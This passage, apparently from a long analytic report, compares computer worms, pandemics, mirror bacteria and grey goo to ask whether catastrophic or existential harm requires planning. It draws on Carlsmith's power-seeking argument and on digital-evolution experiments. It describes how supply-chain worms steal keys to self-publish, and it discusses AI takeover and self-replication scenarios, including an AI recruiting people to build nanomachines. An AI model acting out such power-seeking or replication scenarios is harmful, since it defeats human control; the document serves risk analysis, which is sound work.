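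The direct and indirect losses in this study come to $9.1 billion. That doesn't confirm the White House figure, because the study leaves out Ukraine, Russia, hospitals and unlisted companies, and nobody outside the government knows whether the White House counted customers' lost profits. A total of several billion dollars is well supported, and ten billion is possible, though the evidence for the higher figure is mostly repetition.

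Even at $10 billion, NotPetya cost about 0.012% of world output in 2017, which was about $81 trillion. The world produced that much in a little over an hour. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers estimated that malicious cyber activity of all kinds cost the United States between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016, and even the low estimate is more than five times NotPetya's worldwide cost. Johansmeyer cites three insurance researchers who suggest that a cyberattack becomes economically significant when it costs between 0.2% and 2% of GDP. Ukraine is the only country where NotPetya may have met that standard.

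Johansmeyer concludes that people worry too much about runaway code. He is probably right that they have overestimated the damage so far. But NotPetya and WannaCry are a small sample for inferring a limit on damage, and WannaCry might have cost far more if it had used a better test for sandboxes.

### What would have happened without each cause

These losses had several causes: replication, the payload, the number of computers running the same software, missing patches, and the intentions of the people responsible. Their effects multiply, so the harm can't be divided among them by percentage. For example, the harm required both a worm that could spread and machines vulnerable to it. But one can ask how much of the harm would have remained without any one cause.

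Without replication, WannaCry would have encrypted only the machines that its attackers infected directly. NotPetya would have done more harm, because M.E.Doc would still have delivered it to firms all over Ukraine. Most of those firms would have lost only the computers that ran their accounts, and Maersk would not have lost 49,000 machines. Replication was necessary for nearly all the harm outside Ukraine and probably for much of the harm inside it.

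The payload mattered almost as much. Conficker infected millions of computers, and many of their owners never noticed. If WannaCry had not encrypted files, many of its victims would probably not have noticed it either, and the trusts that shut down their own systems would have had no reason to. Slammer is the exception, because its traffic alone did the damage.

Uniform software affected both the speed and the size of the outbreaks. More than 90% of NHS devices ran the same version of Windows. The growth equation implies that WannaCry would have spread at half the speed if half as many machines had shared the flaw it used. By the time Hutchins registered the address, it would have reached far fewer than half as many machines, unless it had already run out of targets. NotPetya cost the advertising group WPP, whose systems were not fully integrated, about $15 million. Maersk had less than twice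 WPP's assets and lost 20 times as much, although the comparison is rough because a shipping line may also depend more heavily on its computers.

Patching would have done much more to stop WannaCry than NotPetya. Every NHS organisation that WannaCry infected had unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows, so if everyone had installed the March update, there would have been almost no outbreak. NotPetya would still have arrived through M.E.Doc and collected passwords from the computers it infected. Guan and colleagues write that patching a fixed set of flaws has so far been enough to interrupt the spread of worms, but that AI-driven worms are not tied to one flaw. NotPetya is at least a partial exception, because no patch stops a worm from logging in with a valid password.

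Neither worm would have existed without people who wanted to do harm. Intent also explains why NotPetya destroyed data instead of holding it for ransom, but it explains much less about who suffered. Ukraine accounts for only about 11% of the losses that Johansmeyer traced. The GRU may not have minded hurting foreign companies that did business there, but it is unlikely to have wanted to infect Sberbank and Rosneft, Russia's largest bank and its largest oil company. The National Audit Office likewise found that the NHS was not a specific target of WannaCry, which the United States attributes to North Korea. The attackers planned the release and the destruction, but the worms spread well beyond the targets that served their purposes.

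### Shai-Hulud and the package worms

Old weaknesses lasted after 2017, although few organisations can still have been unaware of the need to patch. *Ransomware*, a review of attacks on Windows networks, reports that two years after WannaCry more than a million machines on the public Internet still had the oldest version of the file-sharing service switched on, though some of them presumably had the patch. A newer family of worms, named Shai-Hulud after the giant sandworms in the novel *Dune*, does not need software flaws of this kind. It has been spreading since September 2025 through npm, a public registry from which programmers download packages of JavaScript code.

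Programmers rarely read the packages they install, and a package can include a script that runs automatically during installation. *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) describes how the worms exploit this. The script in an infected package searches the programmer's computer for passwords and access keys, including any that can be used to publish on npm. The worm uses those keys to publish infected versions of every package they cover. When other people install these packages, the cycle repeats on their computers. An attacker has to break into one account to start the process, but doesn't have to do anything to keep it going.

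The worm's rules are as fixed as Slammer's, but it does not need to guess addresses. Each stolen key leads to more packages, and each package already has users who will download it. The security company Sygnia, which helped victims recover, found that the most valuable machines to infect are build servers, which assemble and release a company's software automatically (IntelFusions, *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems*, 2026). A build server may hold keys to the source code, the cloud services and the live product, so the worm can reach all of them without attacking any other machine on the network.

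In August 2026 a variant called ChainDrop spread through some of the most widely used packages on npm. *GitHub Account Breach Fuels Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (Underhill, 2026) traces the outbreak to a compromised account on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports more than 400 affected packages, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* reports more than three times as many. Both articles appeared on 5 August, so the difference may come from counting methods or a few more hours of spread.

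The two billion installations are the normal monthly traffic for these packages, about 2.8 million an hour, much of it from automated systems. Only people who downloaded an infected version before somebody removed it could have caught the worm. The figure indicates how many computers were within reach, and probably only a very small fraction of that number were infected.

The cost of these worms is harder to estimate than the cost of NotPetya. A company that loses 45,000 PCs knows it at once, but stolen keys do no visible damage until somebody uses them. That may happen months later and at a different company, and the victim may never learn where the thief got the keys.

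Defenders can stop an outbreak by deleting the infected versions from the registry and cancelling the stolen keys. Nobody had a central point of control like the registry against Slammer. But Sygnia found that some victims had installed the same infected packages they published to customers, so restoring their software on a rebuilt system could restart the infection. Conficker's victims had reinfected their systems in much the same way with USB sticks. Sygnia advises companies to rebuild the whole release process from sources they trust.

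Cancelling a stolen key can also be risky. In October 2026 a worm of this family spread through the official package of the software company Tensorlake. Antipov (2026), in *Shai-Hulud прошёл через парадный вход. Официальный Tensorlake стал червём*, reports that cancelling a stolen key could trigger a mechanism that destroyed files. A human blackmailer might make the same threat for the same reason, to discourage the victim from acting. The worm, however, follows a rule written in advance, like those in Stuxnet, by developers who correctly guessed what victims would do first. A company that knows about the rule can clean its machines before it cancels the key.

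Old versions have also come back. In September 2026 the security company Aikido found a Shai-Hulud payload in four new npm releases, 111 days after the previous sighting. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Is Shai-Hulud back?* that the payload had got past npm's malware scanning. Cohen's proof does not excuse this failure, because researchers had already documented the payload.

### The Bashe scenario

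Insurers worry about worms more than about most cyberattacks because one worm can hit thousands of their customers on the same day. In *Bashe Attack* (2019), the insurance market Lloyd's of London, the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies and their partners in a Singapore research project estimated the cost of an imaginary ransomware worm. When somebody opens an infected e-mail, the worm encrypts the data on computers across the organisation's network and forwards the e-mail to all of that person's contacts. Within 24 hours it encrypts 30 million devices at more than 600,000 companies.

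The estimated cost is $85 billion in the mildest version of the scenario and $193 billion in the most severe. This covers ransoms, repairs, lost production and disruption to other companies in the supply chain. The higher figure is 19 times the usual estimate for NotPetya and almost four times the $50 billion that Weaver and Paxson calculated for the United States in 2004. It would have been about 0.24% of world output in 2017, just inside the range that Johansmeyer's insurance researchers consider significant.

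Dividing $193 billion by 30 million devices gives about $6,400 per device. That is close to what Maersk lost in one of the worst real cases, about $6,100 for each PC and server it reinstalled ($300 million in total). The figure of 30 million devices is much harder to believe, because it is 150 times the National Audit Office's count for WannaCry, and Conficker took months to infect a few million machines.

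E-mail worms have spread around the world within a day before, as ILOVEYOU did in 2000. But a few large companies now carry much of the world's e-mail, and they could block the worm's message much as npm can delete a package. The scenario requires that nobody stops the worm for a full day and that it has no weakness like the one Hutchins found in WannaCry. A worm could still cause more than $193 billion in losses, because the one in the scenario only encrypts data. One that wrecked equipment, as Stuxnet did, could cost more per machine.

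## The argument since 2021 over whether replication without planning could be catastrophic

NotPetya's $10 billion in damage equaled little more than an hour of world output, and companies such as Maersk rebuilt what they had lost. In the 2021 report that defines agentic planning, Carlsmith gives a reason to expect most technological failures to stay within limits. He describes the damage from a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown as passive. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up and can spread, but it does not work against the people cleaning it up. An AI system that planned to gain and keep power would work against the people responding to it, a relationship Carlsmith calls adversarial.

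He concludes that power-seeking is the most salient way for unintended AI behaviour to cause an existential catastrophe. He takes this term from the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith's argument about systems that do not seek power has three steps:

1. The power such a system already has limits the harm it can do, more easily than it would for a system that seeks power.
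2. The system will not try to keep its power when people move to stop it.
3. It is therefore much harder to see why people would fail to notice, contain and correct the problem before it reached an existential scale.

He does not claim such a catastrophe is impossible, and says at the start of the report that there are many other reasons to worry about AI.

Worms fit this argument less well than plane crashes do, because a worm's copies go on spreading until they run out of machines or somebody stops them. Carlsmith acknowledges the difficulty in footnote 16, attached to his remark about contamination. He grants that pathogens, computer viruses and "grey goo" (imagined microscopic machines that turn their surroundings into copies of themselves) are "a closer analogy" to power-seeking AI, but adds that they too "lack the relevant type of agency and intelligence". He does not explain there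 why a replicator without those qualities would stop short of an existential catastrophe. When he presented the argument at Harvard in March 2022, in *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, he told the audience that a crashed plane "sits there having crashed", but he left replicators out of the main talk.

### How far existing power limits the harm

Carlsmith uses "power" to mean roughly whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objectives. Control of computers clearly fits this definition, and the Slammer worm spread from one computer to at least 75,000 without seeking anything. If a system's existing power means the power it has when it is released, the limit does not hold for replicators.

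A defender of Carlsmith could reply that a worm's existing power includes every machine it can reach by copying itself. However many copies Slammer made, it could infect only computers that ran certain Microsoft software without the patch. Someone with a good survey of the Internet could have estimated the number of vulnerable computers before the worm appeared, but no one could estimate such a limit for a human intruder, who looks for another way in when one is closed.

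On this reading the claim is true of Slammer, but how reassuring it is depends on what the vulnerable machines can do. Turchin and Denkenberger argue in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* that a computer virus could cause a global catastrophe without general intelligence. They say the danger depends on how many machines the virus reaches and how powerful each one is. A virus in nuclear weapons control systems would not have to infect many of them to cause a catastrophe, and one that reached billions of sophisticated, largely autonomous robots might cause human extinction. When they wrote, few computers could directly harm people, but they expected automation to create many that could.

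The viruses they describe are not a pure case of replication without planning, because they expect future viruses to model the outside world and adapt to it. But the robots would be dangerous even if viruses lacked this ability, because a worm as simple as Slammer could also reach robots that all shared one flaw.

### Why worms come back without trying to

Carlsmith is right that a worm does not try to keep the machines it has infected, because trying requires an objective. But a worm can come back without trying to, and people who want to remove one need to know whether it will.

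Some worms, such as Conficker, have carried rules against removal that their authors wrote in advance.

A worm can also return without any such rule, because some copies survive. When an administrator killed every copy of the Morris worm on Utah's main computer, new copies from other machines soon overloaded it again. Contamination does not grow back when a crew removes half of it. If defenders had cleaned half the machines infected with Code Red early in its spread, without patching them, the number of infected machines would have returned to its earlier level in one doubling time, about 23 minutes. Slammer would have taken less than nine seconds.

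Step 3 follows only if the system does not resist removal, and worms often resist removal without trying to. However, they cannot find a new way to resist when the old one stops working. Conficker's copies, for example, gained new defences only while the operators could send them updates.

### Why no worm has been worse

People have noticed most large worms quickly but have not always contained or corrected them. They blocked Slammer only after it had infected nearly every machine it could, and most stopped worrying about Conficker long before it was gone. The record is therefore consistent with Carlsmith's conclusion, but often for reasons other than human intervention. Five features of worms explain much of this record.

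Each worm could infect only a limited number of machines. *AI Replication* (Rohlf, 2024) gives several reasons why large outbreaks became less common, including faster patching and a less uniform Internet. Newer systems also randomise where programs sit in memory, so attacks that rely on fixed locations often fail. Unpublished flaws became so valuable for spying and crime that attackers had less reason to use one up on a conspicuous worm.

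Most worms also depended on one flaw or a handful of them, so a patch that worked against one copy worked against all.

A worm's copies could not adapt, so they all shared any weakness it had, such as WannaCry's check of a web address.

Most worms carried a mild payload or none. This protection is the least dependable of the five, because a worm's author can change the payload at will. The Witty worm carried a destructive payload and still reached nearly all its targets.

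Finally, people can rebuild computers, as Maersk did after NotPetya. Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* that the worm had wiped all but one of the servers that held the company's records of users and their access rights. The surviving server was in Ghana, where a power cut happened to have disconnected it before the worm arrived. Recovery depends on somebody having a clean copy, so a worm that reached every copy would prevent it.

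Of these protections, only the inability to adapt follows from a lack of planning, and even that has an exception, since populations of living things adapt by natural selection. A replicator could lack the other four and still have no model of the world.

### Pandemics

A new disease can spread through almost the whole human population, may have no cure, and kills people who cannot be replaced. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's population in the mid-fourteenth century, and recovery took many generations. Neither the plague bacterium nor the Slammer worm plans, but no worm has caused comparable harm.

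The species survived that outbreak and every earlier one, which suggests that the natural risk of extinction from disease has been low. If the risk were one in 100 each century, the chance of surviving the 2,000 or so centuries that *Homo sapiens* has existed would be about one in 500 million. If it were one in 1,000, the chance would be about one in seven. This evidence is limited because only a species that survived could do the calculation, and because air travel now lets disease spread faster than it could for our ancestors.

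Ord reached a similar view in *The Precipice* (2020). His personal estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century were one in 10,000 from natural pandemics, one in 30 from engineered pandemics, and one in ten from AI that does not share human values. An engineered pathogen would not plan either, but he thought engineered diseases much more dangerous because people might select the features that make them spread and kill.

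Other animals have fared worse. A fungus that infects the skin of amphibians has spread around the world, partly through the animal trade. Ben Scheele and colleagues estimated in 2019 that it had contributed to the decline of at least 501 species and the presumed extinction of 90, although other researchers have questioned how they reached those totals. A disease that infects only one species usually spreads more slowly as its hosts become rare. But the amphibian fungus also lives on species that tolerate it, such as the American bullfrog, which can keep infecting the last members of a vulnerable species.

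Smallpox infected only people, so the virus had no other host in which to persist. The vaccine worked much as a software patch does. If each case of a disease would otherwise infect five people, vaccinating more than 80% of the population with a fully effective vaccine brings the average below one new infection per case, and the disease dies out. The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980.

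### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist, are the clearest proposed case of a replicator that could pose an existential threat without planning. Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout.

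In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in December 2024, Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues warned against creating mirror organisms. A 300-page technical report came out the same day. According to McCarty and Moorhouse's summary in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, such organisms could spread quickly across the world, fatally infect people and drive vulnerable animals and plants to extinction.

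The danger is that immune systems recognise invaders using receptors and enzymes that fit the shapes of other molecules, and many of these would not fit a mirror bacterium. *Microbial Primer*, a review of the subject, judges it quite likely that this mismatch would weaken defences across the tree of life. The bacterium could still grow inside a host by feeding on nutrients that have no left-handed or right-handed form. It would not need toxins or any other special means of causing disease, much as Slammer needed no payload.

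Viruses and amoebae normally keep bacteria in the environment in check, but they would have trouble attacking mirror bacteria. The bacteria might therefore grow like an invasive species and become a continuous source of infection, according to an article in Think Global Health. Slammer stopped because it ran out of machines to infect, and a worm's copies cannot multiply anywhere else. Mirror bacteria, by contrast, could multiply in the environment without hosts, so curing every patient would not end the outbreak.

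Masks, gloves and sterilisation would still work, and scientists might develop mirror antibiotics or vaccines. But *Biological risk from the mirror world* points out that most such measures would protect only the people, animals and crops that received them. The best case it describes for a world overrun by mirror bacteria is that humanity survives with a small number of other species. People could not restore most of the world's ecosystems the way they can restore an infected computer by reinstalling its operating system.

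Nobody has tested these predictions. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria*, a later reply, says that the organisms' behaviour in laboratories and clinics is still uncertain and that discussion has concentrated on the dangers. According to *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards*, experts convened by the British government in January 2025 concluded that many of the risks would remain unclear unless mirror life existed. This is a problem for Carlsmith's third step, because people usually notice and correct a fault by watching what happens, and with mirror life the first thing they observe might be the accident.

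Most of the scientists who have responded accept the warning. Germany's biological safety commission endorsed the recommendations in September 2025. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2026) applied a framework the pair had developed for experiments that make infectious agents more dangerous. It concluded that individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as medicines, are worth pursuing, but that the risks of whole mirror organisms currently far outweigh the benefits.

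There is still time to act on the warning. *Mirror life at the crossroads*, a report on symposia in Japan, estimates that it will be 10 to 30 years before anyone could create mirror life, and Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, still described it as strictly hypothetical in July 2026. If scientists refrain from making it, they will have noticed and corrected the problem in advance, as Carlsmith would expect. But they will have done so because they analysed this particular organism, not because replicators in general are easy to contain.

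### Grey goo and Drexler's retreat from it

The engineer Eric Drexler introduced grey goo in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about building things atom by atom. He imagined a microscopic machine that copies itself in 1,000 seconds. After ten hours there would be more than 68 billion copies, and in less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, if they had not run out of chemicals long before. A worm's early growth is also exponential, and it is limited by the number of vulnerable machines, as Drexler's replicators are by the supply of chemicals. Drexler worried that replicators able to feed on ordinary living matter would not run out soon enough.

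In 2000 the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas calculated how fast such machines could consume the living world. Building copies releases heat. Machines slow enough to warm the Earth by only about 4°C would need around 20 months, and the heat from faster ones would be easier to detect. Freitas thought people who kept watch could discover them early enough to respond. This supports Carlsmith's expectation that people would notice, but it assumes that somebody is monitoring for the machines and has a defence ready.

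Drexler later changed his mind about the likelihood of an accident. In "Safe exponential manufacturing" (2004), he and Chris Phoenix argued that manufacturers would not need machines that live and multiply in the open. A factory can build products, including parts for more factories, with equipment that depends on supplied materials and outside control. A machine that could survive by itself would also need to find its own fuel and raw materials, and engineers would be very unlikely to add these abilities by mistake. Drexler said that year that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo".

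He did not conclude that such a machine was physically impossible, or that it would need to plan to do great harm. Phoenix and Drexler still thought somebody might build one deliberately. Their argument is a reason to think grey goo is much less likely, but it has little bearing on how bad it would be.

### What carries over to software

A worm runs on equipment that people make and maintain. In *A Mutating AI Powered Virus*, the programmer George Hotz, writing as geohot (2026), argues that if all humans died, all the machines would soon stop too, because they could not repair power stations or run the factories that make computer chips. Mirror bacteria, by contrast, would not need anyone to maintain their surroundings.

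Software might still cause an existential catastrophe, because a replicator can destroy its hosts and then die out. But a worm that spreads by fixed rules would stop its own copies if it shut down electricity and networks as it spread. It could do more damage if its payload waited until the worm had spread, but the delay would give defenders time to find it.

People who doubt that anyone could simply switch off a dangerous AI system often cite worms. By the time administrators had unplugged some machines in 1988, copies of the Morris worm were running on others. A common reply is that the largest AI models are much harder to copy. A model of 400 gigabytes is about a billion times the size of Slammer, would take nearly nine hours to send over a connection of 100 megabits per second, and needs powerful chips to run. These limits matter for an AI system that copies itself whole, but a small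 worm can avoid them by sending requests to a model running elsewhere.

Rohlf sees the history of worms as a reason for calm. In 2024 he thought AI systems were extremely unlikely to replicate by themselves in the short to medium term. They would need to find and exploit flaws in real time, which he wrote no model was then sophisticated enough to do, or earn money to pay for computing. He also argued that developers could isolate AI agents with well-understood methods, and that AI's skill at finding flaws would help defenders repair them. Language models have since begun to choose attacks for worms, so his assessment of their abilities is out of date. His point about defenders still applies, because better tools for finding flaws can also reduce the number of vulnerable machines.

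Turchin and Denkenberger draw a more worrying conclusion from the same history. They note that there have always been plenty of people willing to write viruses, and they point to Stuxnet as an example of what a state can build. They also suggest that many AI viruses could appear almost simultaneously. A patch for one would not stop the others, and the people who repair computers would have to deal with all of them at once.

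In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry considers the usual argument, that planners will seek power, weaker and more speculative than scenarios in which AI systems evolve. If he is right, focusing on planning could lead people to watch the wrong systems.

### Three claims about planning

Much of this disagreement comes from conflating three claims: that large harm requires planning, that harm through power-seeking requires it, and that existential harm requires it.

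Worms show that something can do great harm without planning. WannaCry and NotPetya followed fixed rules and caused billions of dollars of damage. The people who wrote them arguably supplied the planning, but Morris did not plan for his worm to overload anyone's computer, and nobody planned the Black Death. Carlsmith does not dispute this, since he grants that systems that do not seek power may cause a lot of harm.

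As Carlsmith uses the term "power-seeking", harm by power-seeking requires planning. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, he counts an AI system as trying to take over the world only if it chooses a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will help it take over. A worm that infected every computer on Earth would not meet this condition, because it does not plan. Worms therefore cannot be counterexamples to the claim that such harm requires planning, but the claim is no reason to think that such a worm would be harmless.

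Carlsmith set out the conditions for an AI system to seek power in more detail in 2025, in the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*. He says there that some of his earlier work was too vague about instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for a very wide range of goals. On his account, the system must be able to make plans, its behaviour must come from those plans, and it must carry them out consistently. It must also consider options that involve seizing power, and care about results far enough ahead for the power to be useful. Finally, seizing power must look better to it than its best alternative, given its chance of success, what it would have to do on the way, and how much it would dislike failing.

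Carlsmith's example is an employee who thinks about stealing $10 million from her company. She has an even chance of getting away with it, but would have to lie, break the law and live in hiding. The company can make theft less attractive by improving her job, or less likely to succeed by improving its security. Carlsmith calls shaping an agent's motives "motivation control" and shaping what it can do "option control". He thinks AI safety will probably need both.

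Only option control, such as patching machines and blocking traffic, works on a worm. Because a worm does not plan, it cannot look for a way around these obstacles, which gives defenders a large advantage. But defenders also cannot deter it or win it over with a better alternative, so they have nothing else to rely on if the obstacles fail.

Carlsmith writes that AI systems without these capacities and motives could still do much useful work and would not be "dangerous in this way", which leaves open whether they could be dangerous in the way a worm or a pathogen is. He also thought that existing AI agents already met many of the conditions, at least weakly, so systems that only replicate may become a smaller part of the problem. Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found no public example of an AI system seeking power against its makers' intentions, whereas worms had by then been doing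 unplanned damage for 35 years.

The history of computer worms is not enough to show whether existential harm requires planning. No worm has come close to causing such harm, but the record is short. If there had been a 2% chance every year of a worm causing a catastrophe, the chance of seeing none in the 38 years since the Morris worm would still have been about 46%. The features that protected people from past worms are better evidence than the number of years without a catastrophe. Some of those features could change, because the people who write worms choose the payloads and companies decide which equipment shares the same software.

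Mirror bacteria are stronger evidence that planning is not necessary for catastrophe. If the scientists who warned about them are right, a single escape could cause mass extinction, and perhaps human extinction, without anything modelling the world or choosing a victim. That would refute the claim that replicators in general must plan to be catastrophic, but it would not show that a computer worm could do the same.

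Someone would still have to plan how to make such a replicator. Natural bacteria are very unlikely to turn into mirror bacteria on their own, because so many of their molecules would have to change together. An AI system could also plan and make a replicator. Asia Times quotes a 2022 scenario in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, imagines an AI that gets people to help it build self-copying nanomachines. The article's author thinks a deadly virus would be easier to make. In either case the AI would need to plan, even though the replicator it released would not.

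The maker need not intend harm, however. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* notes that the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis were enthusiastic about mirror life in their book *Regenesis*. They proposed it as a contained system for experiments because they expected it not to interact with other living things.

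## Whether natural selection could do the work of planning

Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics without planning to. Suppose one bacterium in a million has a mutation that lets it leave 10% more descendants per generation than the others when a drug is present. Its descendants make up half the population after about 145 generations, which takes three days if the bacteria divide every half hour. No bacterium has a model of the drug or compares possible defences. The drug is more likely to kill some bacteria than others, and the survivors pass on whatever helped them survive.

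A single copy of a worm cannot work out a response to an obstacle its author did not foresee. If worms evolved as bacteria do, the population might still get past the obstacle.

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection: individuals must differ from one another, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must inherit the differences. These conditions do not require DNA or living cells, so a population of programs could meet them. Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* uses the conditions to ask whether AI systems could evolve.

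### Slammer and the conditions for selection

Copies of Slammer on fast connections were far more successful than those on slow ones. This advantage came from the machine rather than the program, so when a copy on a fast connection infected a machine with a slow one, the new copy was slow.

Later copies could inherit an advantage only if it was in the worm's 376 bytes, and these almost never changed. Network packets carry a checksum, a number calculated from their contents, so the receiving computer discards nearly all packets that arrive damaged. A memory fault on an infected machine could still have altered a copy, and that copy's descendants would have inherited the change.

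Most changes of this kind would have broken the worm. Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami (2011), in *Darwin Inside the Machines*, report that x86, the machine language of ordinary PCs, tolerates changes to only a fraction of a percent of a program's code. They cite research suggesting that a population evolves best when 10% to 40% of mutations are harmless, because a useful new feature often depends on several earlier changes that have no benefit on their own. Two random changes in a row will both be harmless about one time in 16 if a quarter of mutations are harmless, but only one time in 40,000 if half a percent are.

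Slammer also had little time to evolve. If it started on one machine and spread as the growth equation assumes, a typical copy was only about 11 generations removed from the original. Iliopoulos and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment in which the bacterium *E. coli* took about 31,500 generations to evolve the ability to feed on citrate. They argue that malware could go through that many generations in weeks because computer viruses reproduce so much faster than bacteria. But a worm can do this only if it keeps finding machines to infect, and Slammer ran out of them within minutes.

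Boudry and Friederich count most computer viruses as a marginal case of natural selection because some reproduce more than others, but they have no source of the variation required for selection.

### Tierra and its parasites

Around 1990 the biologist Tom Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer in which programs evolved. He describes it in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*. Tierra's memory had room for about 60,000 instructions. Ray wrote one self-copying program, 80 instructions long, and placed it in the empty memory. Each program received small slices of processor time in turn. Once the memory was 80% full, the system began deleting programs, starting with the oldest and those that made the most errors.

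Tierra also introduced random copying errors, flipping about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so roughly one new program in 12 to 31 contained an error. Ray designed the machine language to tolerate such errors. It had only 32 possible instructions, while a typical machine with 32-bit instructions has, by his count, about four billion. Programs also located parts of their own code by searching for short marker patterns instead of using exact addresses.

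Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. In one case, a single flipped bit turned the marker for a program's copying routine into the marker for the program's end. The program therefore measured its length as 45 instructions and produced offspring of that length, without the copying routine. The offspring could not reproduce alone. But Tierra let programs run, though not overwrite, one another's code, so the offspring used the copying routines of their full-length neighbours. They had only a little over half as much code to copy as those neighbours did.

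Programs 79 instructions long then evolved that resisted these parasites, and later a parasite of 51 instructions got around the resistance. Other programs exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran their copying routine, they took over its processor time and used it to copy themselves, which drove the parasites to extinction. In a longer run, a program evolved that copied three instructions on each pass through its copying loop instead of one. Programmers use the same technique, called unrolling the loop, to make code faster.

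Ray had not designed these attacks and defences into the original program, which could only copy itself. Their succession resembles the contest between Conficker's operators and the working group that fought them. But Conficker's operators responded to what the working group did, while no program in Tierra represented its rivals or predicted what they would do. Mutations arose at random, and those that helped programs leave more copies became common.

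Parasites also evolve in systems other than Ray's. Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg (2021), in *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism*, started simulations with a replicator that copied other replicators. Short parasites appeared almost immediately. In models of this kind, parasites can drive the whole population to extinction unless something keeps groups apart.

### Avida and the origin of complex abilities

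Tierra rewarded only copying. Avida, a later system, also gave programs extra processor time if they performed certain logical operations on numbers. In 2003 Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria and colleagues used Avida to test whether selection could produce a complicated ability in small steps. They started 50 populations from a program that could copy itself but could do none of the operations. The most complex operation, which checks whether two numbers match bit by bit, evolved in 23 of the populations.

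In another 50 populations, the researchers rewarded only the most complex operation, not the simpler ones, and it did not evolve in any of them. A programmer can write ten useless lines because the eleventh will make them useful, but selection cannot favour those ten lines for what they might later become. It therefore usually needs intermediate steps that already help, or at least do little harm.

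### Computational Life, which began without a replicator

Ray and the Avida researchers both started with a self-copying program that a person had written, but in *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues started with random bytes. They filled a simulated "soup" with 131,072 programs of 64 bytes each, in a simple language where only ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions. In each round, the system paired programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result and separated the halves again. A program could overwrite itself or its partner. The researchers set no goal and gave no rewards.

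Self-copying programs took over the soup in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds. To check whether a replicator had been present by chance at the start, the researchers also stopped 1,000 runs after 128 rounds, and found a takeover in only three. The replicators arose mostly because programs kept rewriting one another. Once a program happened to copy itself over its partner, both copies could do the same to others. Takeovers were about as common when the researchers switched random mutation off, and slightly more common, at about 50%, when they also fixed the order in which programs met.

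The result depends heavily on the language. In a version of Forth where a single byte could copy itself, nearly every run produced replicators within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction, none appeared after billions of executions. The shortest replicators the researchers could write were 60 bytes long in SUBLEQ and 25 bytes long in a variant of it. Random bytes match a particular 25-byte string about once in 10^60 tries, and a particular two-byte string once in 65,536.

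### Why the simulations do not carry over to the Internet

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also obtained replicators with the instruction sets of two real processors, the Z80 and the Intel 8080. In the Z80 experiment, simple replicators took over first, and later ones that used more efficient copying instructions replaced them. These results might suggest that ordinary machine code is less of an obstacle than Ray thought, but the programs were only 16 bytes long, and the simulation redirected every memory address to somewhere within the two programs that were running. On an ordinary computer, a program that uses an invalid address usually crashes.

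Programs in the soup also never had to break in, because the system ran each one next to a partner and let it overwrite the partner's code. A worm has to find a vulnerability before another machine will run it, and a random change to its code is far more likely to ruin its method of entry than to produce a second one.

Another difference is that the rules of these worlds stay the same. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) points out that Computational Life runs on a fixed interpreter, the program that carries out the instructions. On the Internet, people patch machines and block traffic, so a slowly evolving worm could lose its means of entry before it found another.

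Ray confined his programs to a simulated computer partly for safety, because evolving programs that ran on real machines might be hard to eradicate, and partly because programs written for one kind of hardware would become obsolete along with it. His third reason was that real machine code might not support much evolution, in which case neither problem would arise.

### Changes in malware, by design and by accident

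Some malware changes its own code. A polymorphic virus encrypts itself differently in each copy, and a metamorphic one replaces its instructions with others that do the same thing. Both methods defeat scanners that search for a fixed sequence of bytes. Iliopoulos and colleagues point out that every copy still behaves the same way, so a defence that recognises the behaviour catches them all. Because the copies differ only in appearance, selection has no new behaviour to build on.

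New behaviour has come from programmers. Attackers created more than 700,000 malicious programs in 2007, and as far as Iliopoulos and colleagues knew, people had designed all of them. People also designed the successive versions of Code Red, Conficker and WannaCry. Smith (2014), in *Malware "Ecology" Viewed as Ecological Succession*, compares 25 years of malware to the way one community of plants replaces another on disturbed ground, with antivirus software and changes in technology favouring some types over others. The comparison fairly describes which types became common, but people wrote the new types, often after studying why the old ones had failed, so this selection does not replace planning.

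A few useful changes have occurred by accident. Iliopoulos and colleagues describe a corrupted copy of CIH, a Windows virus, that most scanners missed. The damage was in code that CIH did not need for copying itself. A bug in Microsoft Word also produced thousands of variants of macro viruses, which are viruses written as small programs inside documents. Many could keep working because the original code made Word ignore errors. These variants were true mutations, since copies could inherit the changes and some helped the virus avoid detection.

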